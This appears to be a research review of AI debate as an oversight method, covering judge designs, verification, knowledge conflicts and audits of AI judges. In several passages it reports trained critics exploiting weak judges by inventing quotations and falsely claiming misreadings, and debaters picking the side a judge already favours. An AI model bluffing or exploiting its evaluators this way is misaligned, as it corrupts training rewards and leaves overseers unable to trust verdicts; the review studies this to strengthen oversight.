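The table gives the gain from debate over consultancy in points, where one point is 0.01 of macro-F1. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct. Each range covers two formats, one with the full speeches and one without rebuttals.

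| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 61–67% | 25–53% |

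In the three successful pairings, debate helped mostly by reducing wrong approvals, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points as a share of all verdicts. Wrong approvals are the more harmful kind of error when verdicts serve as training rewards. Nearly all the improvement came from the critic's opening statement, and the rebuttals made no measurable difference.

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when two conditions hold. First, the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is without a critic. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was either slightly worse than the judge or less than a point better. Second, the judge must verify what the critic says. The gpt-oss judge often did its own checking without a critic, but with one it mostly summarised what the debaters had said.

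One programming problem gives an example of a useful check. The program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, because the root's subtree has size n and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has size at least 1. The proposer's program rejected only totals below n. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked out the minimum for itself, tried a three-node tree with a total that was too small, and found the error.

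The gpt-oss judge handled a similar objection differently. The critic correctly warned that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge drew up a table that included a special rule for zero, which the program didn't have, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

The evidence for the second condition is weaker than these examples suggest, because both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so no pairing combined a better critic with a judge that didn't check. In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, which would also happen if the judge copied the critic. Copying a better critic would be enough to raise accuracy in this kind of test, but it would be a poor policy in training, where the critic would soon learn that the judge accepted whatever it said.

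Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings, and they note that it is hard to separate from general differences in ability. Their statistics can't rule out a gain of up to about three to five points in the two unsuccessful pairings. The checking rates come from labels that Claude Opus gave a sample of the programming verdicts, and nobody has compared those labels with a human reader's. Still, a fall from 82% to 31% is too large to be sampling error.

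The size of the gain also depends on the prompt. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and trace an example itself. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions, the larger Qwen pairing's gain fell from 14 points to about 7, because the judge did better without a critic and no worse with one. Using the 122B model as the judge, with the original instructions, cut the gain to 3.3 points for the same reason. With both changes, the gain was 1.9 points, which could have been chance. The gpt-oss judge got worse in every format with the shorter prompt, partly because it began to produce verdicts that the software couldn't read. Developers therefore can't assume that an instruction to verify will affect every judge in the same way.

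### Judges that can't check

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues came closer to testing what happens in training when a judge can't verify claims. Their weakened judge couldn't reason privately and had fewer than fifty words for its verdict, so it was unlikely to solve the mathematics problems itself. The critic learned to invent quotations and to claim falsely that the author had misread the question, and these bluffs easily swayed the judge. When the author could reply, the judge went back to discussing the mathematical details in its short verdicts.

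In the 2024 experiments by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, by contrast, asking judges to reason privately before answering made them less accurate or had no clear effect, perhaps because weak judges preferred their own reasoning to the debaters' better arguments. The models were older, but the debaters also hadn't been trained against the judge. A judge can do well by relying on a stronger debater until that debater learns to exploit it. Letting the judge reason for itself may therefore reduce accuracy slightly at first but prevent much larger losses later.

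Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested judges on expert-level questions on which two stronger models disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were right about 20% of the time alone and 49% after a debate, which is roughly what they would have scored by picking one of the two answers at random. They were right 57% of the time when they instead read two arguments that the models had written independently.

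Jiang and colleagues' alternative, collaboration, lets the two models look for the source of their disagreement and revise their answers. This raised the judges' accuracy to 62%, but the judge contributed little. In the cases they report for GPT-4o-mini, the judge accepted the models' agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The method assumes that both models are honest, and if they agreed on a falsehood, a judge like this would almost certainly accept it. With stronger judges, debate did about three points better than collaboration. This fits Elasky and colleagues' view that an adversarial exchange helps a judge that can follow up what it learns.

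### Checks that go wrong

A judge can also do harm by checking badly. In one of Elasky and colleagues' debates, the proposer and critic both correctly said that a program worked. The judge overruled them, reasoning that the program could write to position −1 of a list, which in Python means the last item, and so overwrite good data. The judge was right about what −1 means in Python, but the preceding line made the program skip that step whenever the position was −1.

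A notice rule wouldn't have prevented this mistake, since the outside fact was correct and the judge had misread the record. A disclosure requirement probably would have, because either debater could have pointed to the line in the record. Elasky and colleagues suspect that their prompt contributed to the mistake, since they had asked the judge to look for a failing example and the judge invented one.

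Judges more often erred by checking too little, or by checking only what the debaters had chosen. On the grid puzzles, in at least 89% of wrong approvals, the judge accepted the proposer's rule and confirmed it on the proposer's worked examples. On the programming problems, the judge used only test cases from the debate in 35% to 70% of wrong approvals.

This is a problem for a judge that must decide only on the arguments presented. Testing the proposer's work on a new input adds no outside fact, but it may expose a flaw that neither debater mentioned, giving the judge an objection of its own. Forbidding such tests would let the proposer decide how anyone examines its work. It would be better to let the judge choose its own tests and put any new flaw to the debaters before ruling on it.

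Another experiment tested what happens when a judge can make only a few checks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote descriptions of three fictional continents, including their governments, wars and trade. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, debated each of 106 questions about these places three times, with one copy always defending a wrong answer. The judge was either a third copy or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The judge couldn't read the descriptions, but it could ask a separate model that had them whether the text supported an assertion from the debate, and get the answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

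| Questions allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% | Not tested |

With the 70B judge, the dishonest side won about six of 318 debates when the judge couldn't check anything and about 30 when it could check two assertions. The experimenter read the debates that a judge decided correctly when it couldn't check assertions but incorrectly when it could. In about 60% of these debates with the larger judge, the fact-checking model had wrongly contradicted the honest debater. For example, the judge asked whether one government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said the government had paid and mentioned no dispute, but the model answered no. In about 80% of these debates with the smaller judge, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and then trusted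 the rest of the argument too much.

The perfect score with 20 questions comes from only 39 debates. A judge that still erred at the original 1.9% rate would have nearly an even chance of making no errors in 39 debates, so the score doesn't show that plentiful checking is better than none. The experiment may also understate how much checking helps against a determined liar. In the published sample debate, the dishonest side admits most of the facts and disputes their importance. A debater that invented facts would be harder to catch by reading alone, but a single good check could expose it.

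*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* argues that a passed check should count as evidence only if it had a known chance of failing when the overall claim was false. Its example is a conference organiser testing an AI system's claim that a schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule must meet ten requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a faulty schedule has at least a one in ten chance of failing, whatever the system says. A judge that checks the statement a debater emphasised most has no such guarantee. Each check also gives a true claim another chance to fail. If a check wrongly fails 2% of the time and one failure is enough for rejection, five checks will reject a true claim nearly 10% of the time.

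This suggests that an AI judge should check statements that the verdict depends on, choose among them unpredictably, and show the result to both debaters. In the fictional-world experiment, the honest debater had no chance to explain that the text didn't mention a dispute.

### Asking the debaters questions

An investigating judge can also question the debaters, but so far this has done little to improve accuracy. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions after each round. AI judges didn't benefit either, so Kenton, Siegel and colleagues left questions out of their debates. Elasky and colleagues let Qwen3.5-122B ask questions, found no significant effect and dropped them too.

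Khan and colleagues were surprised by this, because questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever it is most unsure about. But their judges hadn't read the story, and as Damaška pointed out about trial judges, it is hard to ask good questions without already knowing something about the case. None of these experiments tested a judge who remembered something relevant that the debaters didn't know, such as the old warning about the library function. Asking which version is installed could change the verdict in that case, even if questions rarely change verdicts about science fiction stories.

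A judge could also use its turns to get a reply to its reasoning before ruling. In Michael and colleagues' debates, judges decided when to stop, and each extra round slightly reduced their score. In a third of the wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, so neither debater could answer the judge's latest reasoning. Judges may also have stopped early in many debates they got right. Even so, requiring the judge to state its reasons and hear one reply before ruling would take little extra effort and would address this kind of error.

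### Checking a claim or recalling a fact

Suppose the record in the thread-safety dispute includes the function's source code. The judge can then check Alice's claim by reading the code to see whether two threads write to the same variable. If it misreads the code, Alice can point to the line that prevents the conflict. But if the judge relies on a warning it remembers, it is adding a fact from outside the record, and Alice can't tell from the code whether anyone issued that warning or which version it concerned.

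Elasky and colleagues' results support letting the judge check claims in this way instead of only summarising the arguments. They don't show that a judge should use remembered facts about the case, because the problem and the solution contained everything the judge needed except general knowledge, such as how Python works. The hidden-story experiments don't show this either. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used some general-knowledge questions that a judge could answer from memory, but the judge's final answer doesn't show whether it remembered the fact, worked it out or believed a debater.

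Checking can also require the judge to solve the whole problem. In the training experiments by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, even if the reasoning was faulty. After finding a flaw, it might still have to work out the answer itself, which is much harder than confirming that one step is wrong. A developer can avoid this by asking the judge to rule on the disputed step, as the theorems about debate assume, but a correct answer with one bad step would then lose.

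No experiment has yet separated the effect of a judge checking claims from the effect of it remembering facts about the case. Researchers could test this by giving the same judge the same debates under different instructions: to check claims but ignore remembered facts about the case, to use those facts without telling the debaters, or to tell the debaters before using them. Some of the judge's memories would have to be correct and others out of date, as with functions that changed between versions of a software library. The researchers would also need to find out what the judge remembered before each debate, much as Carro and colleagues recorded judges' beliefs.

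A full test would then train debaters against each version of the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues did train their debaters, but on mathematics, where correct facts don't go out of date. We therefore can't tell from their results how quickly a debater would learn to repeat a judge's outdated beliefs about software, or whether having to disclose those beliefs would slow that learning.

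## Experiments with judges who already hold a belief

Michael and colleagues used judges who knew almost nothing about the stories being debated, and recommended that later researchers test judges who hold strong but inaccurate beliefs about the question. Several studies have since compared what judges believed before a debate with their verdicts afterwards.

A judge's false belief can do harm in two ways. The judge may give too much credit to the side that agrees with the belief, even if neither debater knows about it. Or the debaters may find out about the belief and argue for it. Telling the judge to decide only on the arguments presented might help with either problem, but the evidence on each comes from different experiments.

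### People who began with the wrong answer

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have built aircraft that reach the speed of sound, or that they haven't managed to do so reliably. They then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. Someone who believes the false general statement will probably pick the second specific one. Most participants then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the specific statements, and chose again. The debaters didn't know what the participants believed.

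The study analysed answers from 507 people in five conditions. In each condition, roughly half the people started with the correct general belief. The main result comes from 92 people who each read one debate and decided alone. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant instead. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop that could be due to chance, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

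The 92 debate judges started with 38 right answers and 54 wrong ones. After the debates, they had abandoned only four of the right answers and corrected 19 of the wrong ones. Guessing at random would also have made them more accurate, because they started below 50%, but they would have lost about half of their right answers. The debates therefore seem to have given them real information.

The judges' beliefs still affected how they read the debates. Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among judges with the mistaken general belief and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those with the correct one, though neither rise is statistically significant by itself. After reading debates from the same set, the two groups were still 26 points apart, down from 42. Some of the remaining gap may reflect other things the better-informed group knew, but it roughly indicates how much a belief can still influence judges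 after a debate.

### AI judges with and without an assigned belief

The AI judges already knew most of the answers, so Carro and colleagues created judges with false beliefs by writing a general belief into their instructions. The belief was true for half of the verdicts and false for the other half. The table gives accuracy before and after the debate, in per cent.

| Judge | No assigned belief | True belief assigned | False belief assigned |
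|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 79.0 | 91.4 → 93.4 | 13.1 → 8.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 → 90.4 | 86.4 → 99.5 | 16.7 → 5.6 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.9 | 89.9 → 95.0 | 17.7 → 26.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 99.0 → 100 | 6.1 → 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 97.0 → 100 | 3.5 → 20.2 |

Without an assigned belief, only GPT-5.2's improvement is statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's fall isn't, though it comes close (p = 0.068).

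Given a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o corrected some of their errors, while GPT-5.2 moved further towards it. Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards whichever belief it was given. Its shifts in the table could be chance, but they were larger when the researchers tested it on a related question that the debate hadn't covered. In that test, its accuracy rose from 88.9% to 96.5% with a true belief and fell from 14.7% to 5.6% with a false one.

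GPT-5.2 gives the clearest example of a belief distorting how a judge reads a debate. After the same debates, it was right 90.4% of the time with no assigned belief and 5.6% of the time with a false one. However, the judge was told to answer from the assigned point of view, and to revise that view if the arguments were strong enough. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may partly have been following instructions. A model that picked up an outdated warning in training hasn't been told to defend it, so it may be easier to correct than a judge with an assigned belief.

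An AI judge's confidence is little help in spotting the problem. Panels of AI judges were 4 to 13 points more confident in answers that matched their assigned belief than in answers that didn't. After the researchers adjusted for this, confidence was only 3.5 points higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. Human confidence was more informative. Among people who had read a debate, those who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall.

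Using a varied panel of judges may help more than relying on the judges' confidence. When seven judges from several models discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so the mix of models may not fully explain the gain.

### Why a fall from a high start matters

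A confined judge has to defer to the debate whenever its own knowledge points the other way. This helps only if the debate is more reliable than that knowledge. The people in the debate condition had little accuracy to lose, since they began at 41.3%. Claude Sonnet 4, with no assigned belief, gave 162 right answers out of 190 before the debates and 150 afterwards, so it would have got 12 more right by ignoring them.

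Claude changed its answer 22 times, 17 times for the worse and five for the better. Most of its initial answers were right, so changing 22 at random would have made about 19 of them worse. Reading the debates therefore barely helped it choose which answers to change.

GPT-5.2 began at almost the same level and changed 15 answers, 13 of them for the better. A knowledgeable judge can therefore gain from a debate if it can tell when an argument is more reliable than what it remembers. A developer could check this by counting how often a judge switches from wrong to right and from right to wrong on questions with known answers.

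Both models were free to use what they knew. If Claude had been told to decide only on the arguments presented, it would have had to set aside its 162 right answers and work them out again from the debates. Nobody tested this, but a judge that lost accuracy when it was free to keep its answers seems a poor candidate for that instruction.

The result might not hold for every subject. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and their judges had probably seen the relevant facts in training. In a dispute about a recent software release, the debaters may well know more than the judge, in which case deferring to them would make more sense.

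### Judges with strong opinions about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people who broadly accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them.

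Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, from 64.2% to 71.1% for mainstream judges and from 62.0% to 69.0% for sceptics. The paper also reports a 15.2-point benefit for mainstream judges, but this compares debate with consultancy, and about half of it arises because consultancy lowered those judges' accuracy. For sceptics, debate's advantage over consultancy was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

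The two groups started out almost equally accurate, so a person's general opinion barely predicted whether they would get a specific claim right. For example, someone who believes that masks work might reject the true claim that home-made cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Choosing judges for their mainstream views would have helped a developer very little here.

How confident judges were in their initial answer seems to have mattered more. After a debate, judges who had started with a wrong answer corrected it 61.5% of the time if their confidence had been low and 33.3% if it had been high. This fits the idea that a firm belief changes how people read the arguments.

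The consultancies in this study show the risk of too much deference. In 140 sessions, the consultant argued for a false answer to a judge who had started with the true one, and in about half of them the judge gave up the true answer.

Rahman and colleagues also gave AI judges personas that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without personas. Carro and colleagues, however, found that assigning false beliefs made AI judges far less accurate. An assigned belief can evidently help or hurt depending on how the researchers set it up. This is another reason to be cautious about treating it as a substitute for a belief acquired in training.

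### Trusting the source and weighing the evidence

A judge can also hold a belief about the system whose answer it is assessing. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them that the model was usually but not always right. Everyone could discuss the question with the model, but half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not more accurate overall. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when they were false.

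Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. This may be partly because people answered from their own knowledge when they had any and deferred to the chatbot otherwise. This is some support for an open judge, but only while the judge knows things the debaters don't. Recchia and colleagues expect that advantage to shrink as models improve.

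They argue that the judge ideally wouldn't know which side the model being assessed favours. When one model proposes a solution and another criticises it, the judge does know, because the proposer chose its own answer. Telling the judge to rely only on the record can't remove the influence of this knowledge, because the record shows which model proposed the solution.

Restricting judges to the arguments presented can't remove their reading habits either. In the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, people were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Only 30% of the people who read a manipulated debate could tell which side was using the manipulative style. Those who could tell chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

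Of the 242 participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as a suspect's motive or opportunity. Liu and colleagues suggest testing checklists that make judges assess the evidence and the logic before they decide. Such a checklist would suit any of the four judge designs.

### What debaters do with a judge's beliefs

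In the 2026 experiments, the debaters didn't know what their judges believed. Carro and colleagues had described the judge to the models in their 2025 study, and the models tended to switch to the side that suited the judge. When the researchers gave no description, the models rarely abandoned their own view, so the description seems to have caused the switching.

Having an opponent didn't reliably discourage switching. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often when they would argue alone, while the two OpenAI models switched more often when they would face an opponent.

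Choosing the side a judge already favours may well help a debater win. The actual judge in that study was Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was told to be objective. Across debates on the same question, it chose the same side about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's own beliefs mattered, although some sides may have been easier to defend.

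A debater can learn from its rewards during training which claims win, even if nobody describes the judge to it. In Arnesen, Rein and Michael's *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training the debaters made the judge's verdicts more accurate. But the experimenters assigned each debater its side, so the debaters couldn't learn to pick the answer the judge preferred.

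More recent studies let the model choose its answer. In 2026 Wells and co-authors trained debaters on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI as the judge. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposed solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge. A model's answers can therefore improve even while the verdicts used to train it get worse.

Kenton and colleagues had better results using harder problems and more capable models. When they trained a model without a critic, the judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable, and the model's solutions improved at first and then got worse. With a critic, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and held up as training continued. Training on the known correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic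 and training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of the critic's speeches to achieve this, and they still expect debaters to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding a critic for bringing the judge to the true verdict. This critic learned slowly, although another learned well when given the simpler task of labelling solutions right or wrong. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have stuck too closely to its first assessment. If the judge did stick too closely to that assessment, its own opinion was keeping it from accepting true arguments, which would be a reason to have it decide only on the arguments presented.

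### Is a confined judge harder to predict?

If a judge ignored what it remembered, debaters couldn't win by repeating its false memories. They could still learn its other habits, such as favouring the first or second speaker, which don't depend on what it believes about the question. Like the readers of the detective stories, the small AI judges tested by Carro and colleagues favoured whichever argument came first. Gemma 3 4B, with no assigned belief, was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the truth came first and 27.3% when it came second. In the 2025 experiments, Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the second speaker when that speaker could see the first one's argument before replying.

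Debaters may also gain more from learning a judge's general habits than its particular beliefs. Kenton and colleagues found that what a model learned about pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than what it learned from training on correct answers. They suggest that an AI judge's exploitable errors may be much the same from one question to the next. A false memory about one library function helps a debater only when that function comes up. Suppose such false memories could decide 20 debates in every 1,000. A habit that shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points, as the manipulated styles did in the detective stories, would add about 86 wins per 1,000 debates, and the debater could practise exploiting it in every debate. Broader beliefs, such as that adding threads to billing software usually goes wrong, would matter more often than a single false memory.

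A developer could find out what debaters have learned by moving them to a new judge with different recorded beliefs. If their false answers kept winning, they would probably have learned to exploit general weaknesses in judges, which restricting the first judge to the arguments presented wouldn't have prevented. If the false answers stopped winning, the debaters may have been relying on the first judge's beliefs.

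A judge confined to the arguments presented accepts falsehoods that nobody challenges, so debaters gain a reason to predict what their opponent will miss. This may still be better than having them exploit the judge's false beliefs, because the opponent can learn and the judge usually can't. Kenton and colleagues kept the judge fixed throughout training, so debaters could have kept exploiting any false belief it held. They trained the critic alongside the model it was criticising. When they tried a critic that didn't train, the results were no better than with no critic. A developer who confines the judge therefore has to keep training the critic, and to check that it is still learning to catch the falsehoods that the judge can no longer reject on its own.

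## Whether a language model can be made to ignore what it knows

People who favor confining the judge to the record assume that a model told to decide on the record alone will do so. A developer can try to confine the judge by telling it not to use its other knowledge, or by setting up the debate so that the judge lacks the relevant knowledge or can't connect it to the case. Telling the judge is much easier, since it takes one sentence in a prompt, but it leaves the knowledge in place.

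### What researchers write in the prompt

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates between ten models and had six AI judges decide each one. In the prompt, they instructed the judges to rely solely on the arguments in the text and added, "Do not introduce outside knowledge or opinions." Judges could consider an unstated assumption only if the arguments clearly and necessarily implied it.

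Under the same prompt, the judge must also say whether each cited source is "generally considered reliable and unbiased". No judge can answer that from the transcript alone, so the judge has to use background knowledge, which the prompt forbids elsewhere.

We can't tell from the verdicts whether the judges obeyed. All six judges agreed in only 23 of the 60 debates, and the side opposing the motion won 71.7% of the time. The judges' outside opinions could have caused this, but so could different readings of the same text, and policy motions have no answer key to check the verdicts against. Prasad and Nguyen were mainly studying the debaters' confidence and didn't rely on these verdicts for their main findings.

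Carro and colleagues also told their AI judges not to rely on "general knowledge or external information". But their prompt for a single judge included the answer that judge had given before the debate, with an instruction to take it into account. The judge was therefore only partly confined to the arguments presented. If it had recalled the right answer, it could keep that answer, but it wasn't supposed to bring in other facts to defend it.

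### When the reference answer is false

Researchers call it a "knowledge conflict" when the text given to a model contradicts what it learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts for 13 AI judges in a much simpler task than judging a debate. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to say whether the candidate was correct according to the reference.

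The researchers then replaced the reference with a false one. If the true answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the false reference might be another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, or an unrelated person taken from a different question. With Lehmann as the reference, a judge following its instructions should accept "Lehmann" and reject "Buffon". The table shows percentage accuracy on science questions with the true reference and then with the false one.

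| Judge | Plausible false reference | Random false reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.1 → 77.1 | 98.5 → 49.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.0 → 78.8 | 96.0 → 36.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 91.7 → 72.6 | 98.6 → 49.3 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.2 → 95.7 | 99.0 → 85.2 |
| GPT-5 | 99.4 → 98.1 | 97.6 → 95.3 |

Half the candidates matched the reference, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%, and one that graded only from memory would score close to zero. Lee and colleagues found the largest drop where the candidate matched the false reference, which suggests that judges often rejected these answers for being untrue. Llama scored 36.2%, so it must also have approved at least a quarter of the true answers that contradicted the reference.

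The judges seem to have understood the task, since a judge's accuracy hardly changed when the researchers used its own mistaken answer as the new reference. Judges also followed the reference more readily on facts that change quickly than on permanent ones, perhaps because their beliefs about the changing facts were weaker. This is mildly encouraging for disputes about software versions, as long as the judge realises that a library function's behaviour can change.

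Firmer instructions helped GPT-4o only partly, reducing its loss of accuracy with random false references by 30% to 40%, depending on the question set. On the science questions, the loss fell from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased that loss to 66.2 points, but it helped on every question set when the false reference was plausible.

Lee and colleagues' results for GPT-5 don't support their conclusion that AI judges have a fundamental limitation. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any set of questions. It is more than a year old, so a developer using last year's model as a judge could probably expect it to follow instructions about as well on this task.

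Testing whether a judge ignores what it knows is harder in a debate, because nobody tells the judge which answer the record supports. A judge that only has to compare a name with a reference has plainly disobeyed if it gets the answer wrong. But a debate judge has to weigh disputed evidence, and a remembered fact can affect how convincing an argument seems without the judge breaking any explicit instruction.

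Models can also make the opposite mistake and trust bad text over their own sound judgement. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes research in which models checking code caught fewer flaws after reading false assurances from an analysis tool, and instructions didn't reliably fix this. It concludes that how far a model follows the information it receives depends on the task and on how that information is presented. A developer therefore can't infer from one kind of test how a judge will behave in another.

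*Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that when a judge answers a question itself before grading other answers, its grading performance depends mainly on its own knowledge. A developer who wants a judge to decide only on the arguments, but also wants to record what the model believes before the debate, should therefore put the question to a separate copy.

### Jurors, judges and earlier scores

Courts have long told jurors to disregard things they shouldn't have heard. In 2006 Steblay and co-authors combined 48 studies and found that inadmissible evidence still influenced verdicts after a judge told jurors to ignore it. Jurors complied better when the judge explained why the evidence was inadmissible.

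Professional judges have trouble with this too. In experiments published in 2005, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski found that information such as a privileged conversation between lawyer and client affected judges' decisions even though the judges knew they shouldn't use it. Whether the judges could ignore information seemed to depend on what kind it was, since they did disregard a confession that police had obtained by violating the suspect's right to a lawyer.

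*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports a similar effect in AI judges. The experimenters attached random scores to the work under review and presented them as earlier evaluations. Across 185,271 valid responses, seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when shown these numbers. In a separate test on 441 items from industry, a warning seemed to cancel the effect on GPT-4.1's accuracy, with a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. But *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites a finding that an instruction to disregard earlier scores didn't remove their effect. The anchoring paper recommends leaving out irrelevant scores wherever possible.

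An earlier score is easier to deal with than a memory, because the developer can delete it. The jury research suggests that giving the reason for a ban on outside knowledge could make the ban more effective. For example, "Your knowledge of this library may be out of date" might work better than "use only the arguments presented", and a developer could easily compare the two.

Courts don't depend on instructions alone either. They also limit what jurors know. They usually decide whether evidence is admissible while the jury is out of the room, and they dismiss jurors who know too much about the case.

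### Removing the knowledge instead

A developer has several ways to keep knowledge from the judge, and each also takes away something useful.

| Method | What it removes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden documents | Facts found only in a text that the judge hasn't read | The judge can't check a quotation against the rest of the text |
| Invented worlds | Nearly all remembered facts about the case | The debate can't settle a real question |
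| Replaced names | The link between the case and what the judge remembers about it | The judge can't look anything up by name or consider a source's reputation |
| Older judge | Facts from after its training cutoff | It keeps outdated facts and usually reasons less well |
| Smaller judge | Some facts, unpredictably | It is worse at following and checking arguments |
| Targeted unlearning | Facts the developer selects | It may damage related knowledge |

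Hiding a passage from the judge and setting the debate in an invented world are mainly research methods. Debate has had its clearest successes when the judge couldn't see the passage, but the company in the thread-safety dispute wants the judge to see the code. A judge also keeps its general beliefs in an invented world, so it may still assume that a war between two imaginary countries disrupted their trade.

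Replacing names is more practical for real disputes. The developer could rename the library "Library A" throughout the record, including the source code and release notes. The judge could still check whether two threads write to the same variable, but nothing obvious would prompt it to recall the old warning. It might still recognise the library from distinctive code, in which case renaming would not help.

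An older judge would be a particularly bad choice here, because it might remember the warning but not a later fix.

Using a smaller model as the judge doesn't solve the problem, because small models still know too much. Carro and colleagues tested three small open models, which picked the right statement 68% to 74% of the time before reading a debate, well above the 50% expected from guessing. All three did worse after reading the debates, though only Gemma's fall, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was statistically significant. Choosing a smaller judge may reduce its ability to follow an argument more than it reduces its unwanted knowledge.

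Targeted unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose particular information. The developer has to know in advance which facts will matter, and the model may retain a fact even if it no longer states it when asked the usual questions. Removing everything about one software library might also weaken the judge's general understanding of thread safety.

Carro and colleagues tried a different intervention that shows how such side effects can arise. They constrained the small models' internal activity to make them hold a chosen general belief. This had little effect on Llama, whose rate of wrong answers rose only from about 26% to 34% when they steered it towards false beliefs. Gemma's accuracy fell even when they steered it towards the correct beliefs, from 72.3% to 61.5% before it had read any debate.

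### A swap audit, step by step

Whichever method developers choose, they need to test whether the judge's memory still affects the verdict. One possible test, based on Lee and colleagues' swapped references, is for an auditor to keep the arguments the same, change the underlying fact, and check whether the verdict changes.

1. Ask a separate copy of the judge about many library functions, and select those on which it states a confident belief.
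2. Prepare a debate about each function, including a document that settles the question and agrees with the judge's belief.
3. Make a second version in which the document supports the opposite answer. Edit the debaters' speeches only where they mention the changed fact.
4. Copy both versions, replacing the names of the library and function with invented ones.
5. Give each version to a fresh copy of the judge, in both speaking orders, and count how often the verdict follows the record.

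Suppose an auditor does this for 200 functions and gets the following results. The numbers are invented and, for simplicity, include only one verdict per version.

| Verdicts that follow the record | Record agrees with the judge's belief | Record contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Real names | 190 of 200 (95%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Invented names | 186 of 200 (93%) | 186 of 200 (93%) |

The judge follows the record in 95% of ordinary debates, where the record agrees with what it believes, but in only 75% of debates where the two conflict. An auditor who looked only at ordinary debates might conclude that the judge was obeying its instructions. When the names are replaced with invented ones, the judge follows the same altered record 93% of the time, so it can read the document. The difference of 18 percentage points, or 36 verdicts, is the estimated effect of recognising the library, with a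 margin of error of about seven points if the two groups are treated as separate samples.

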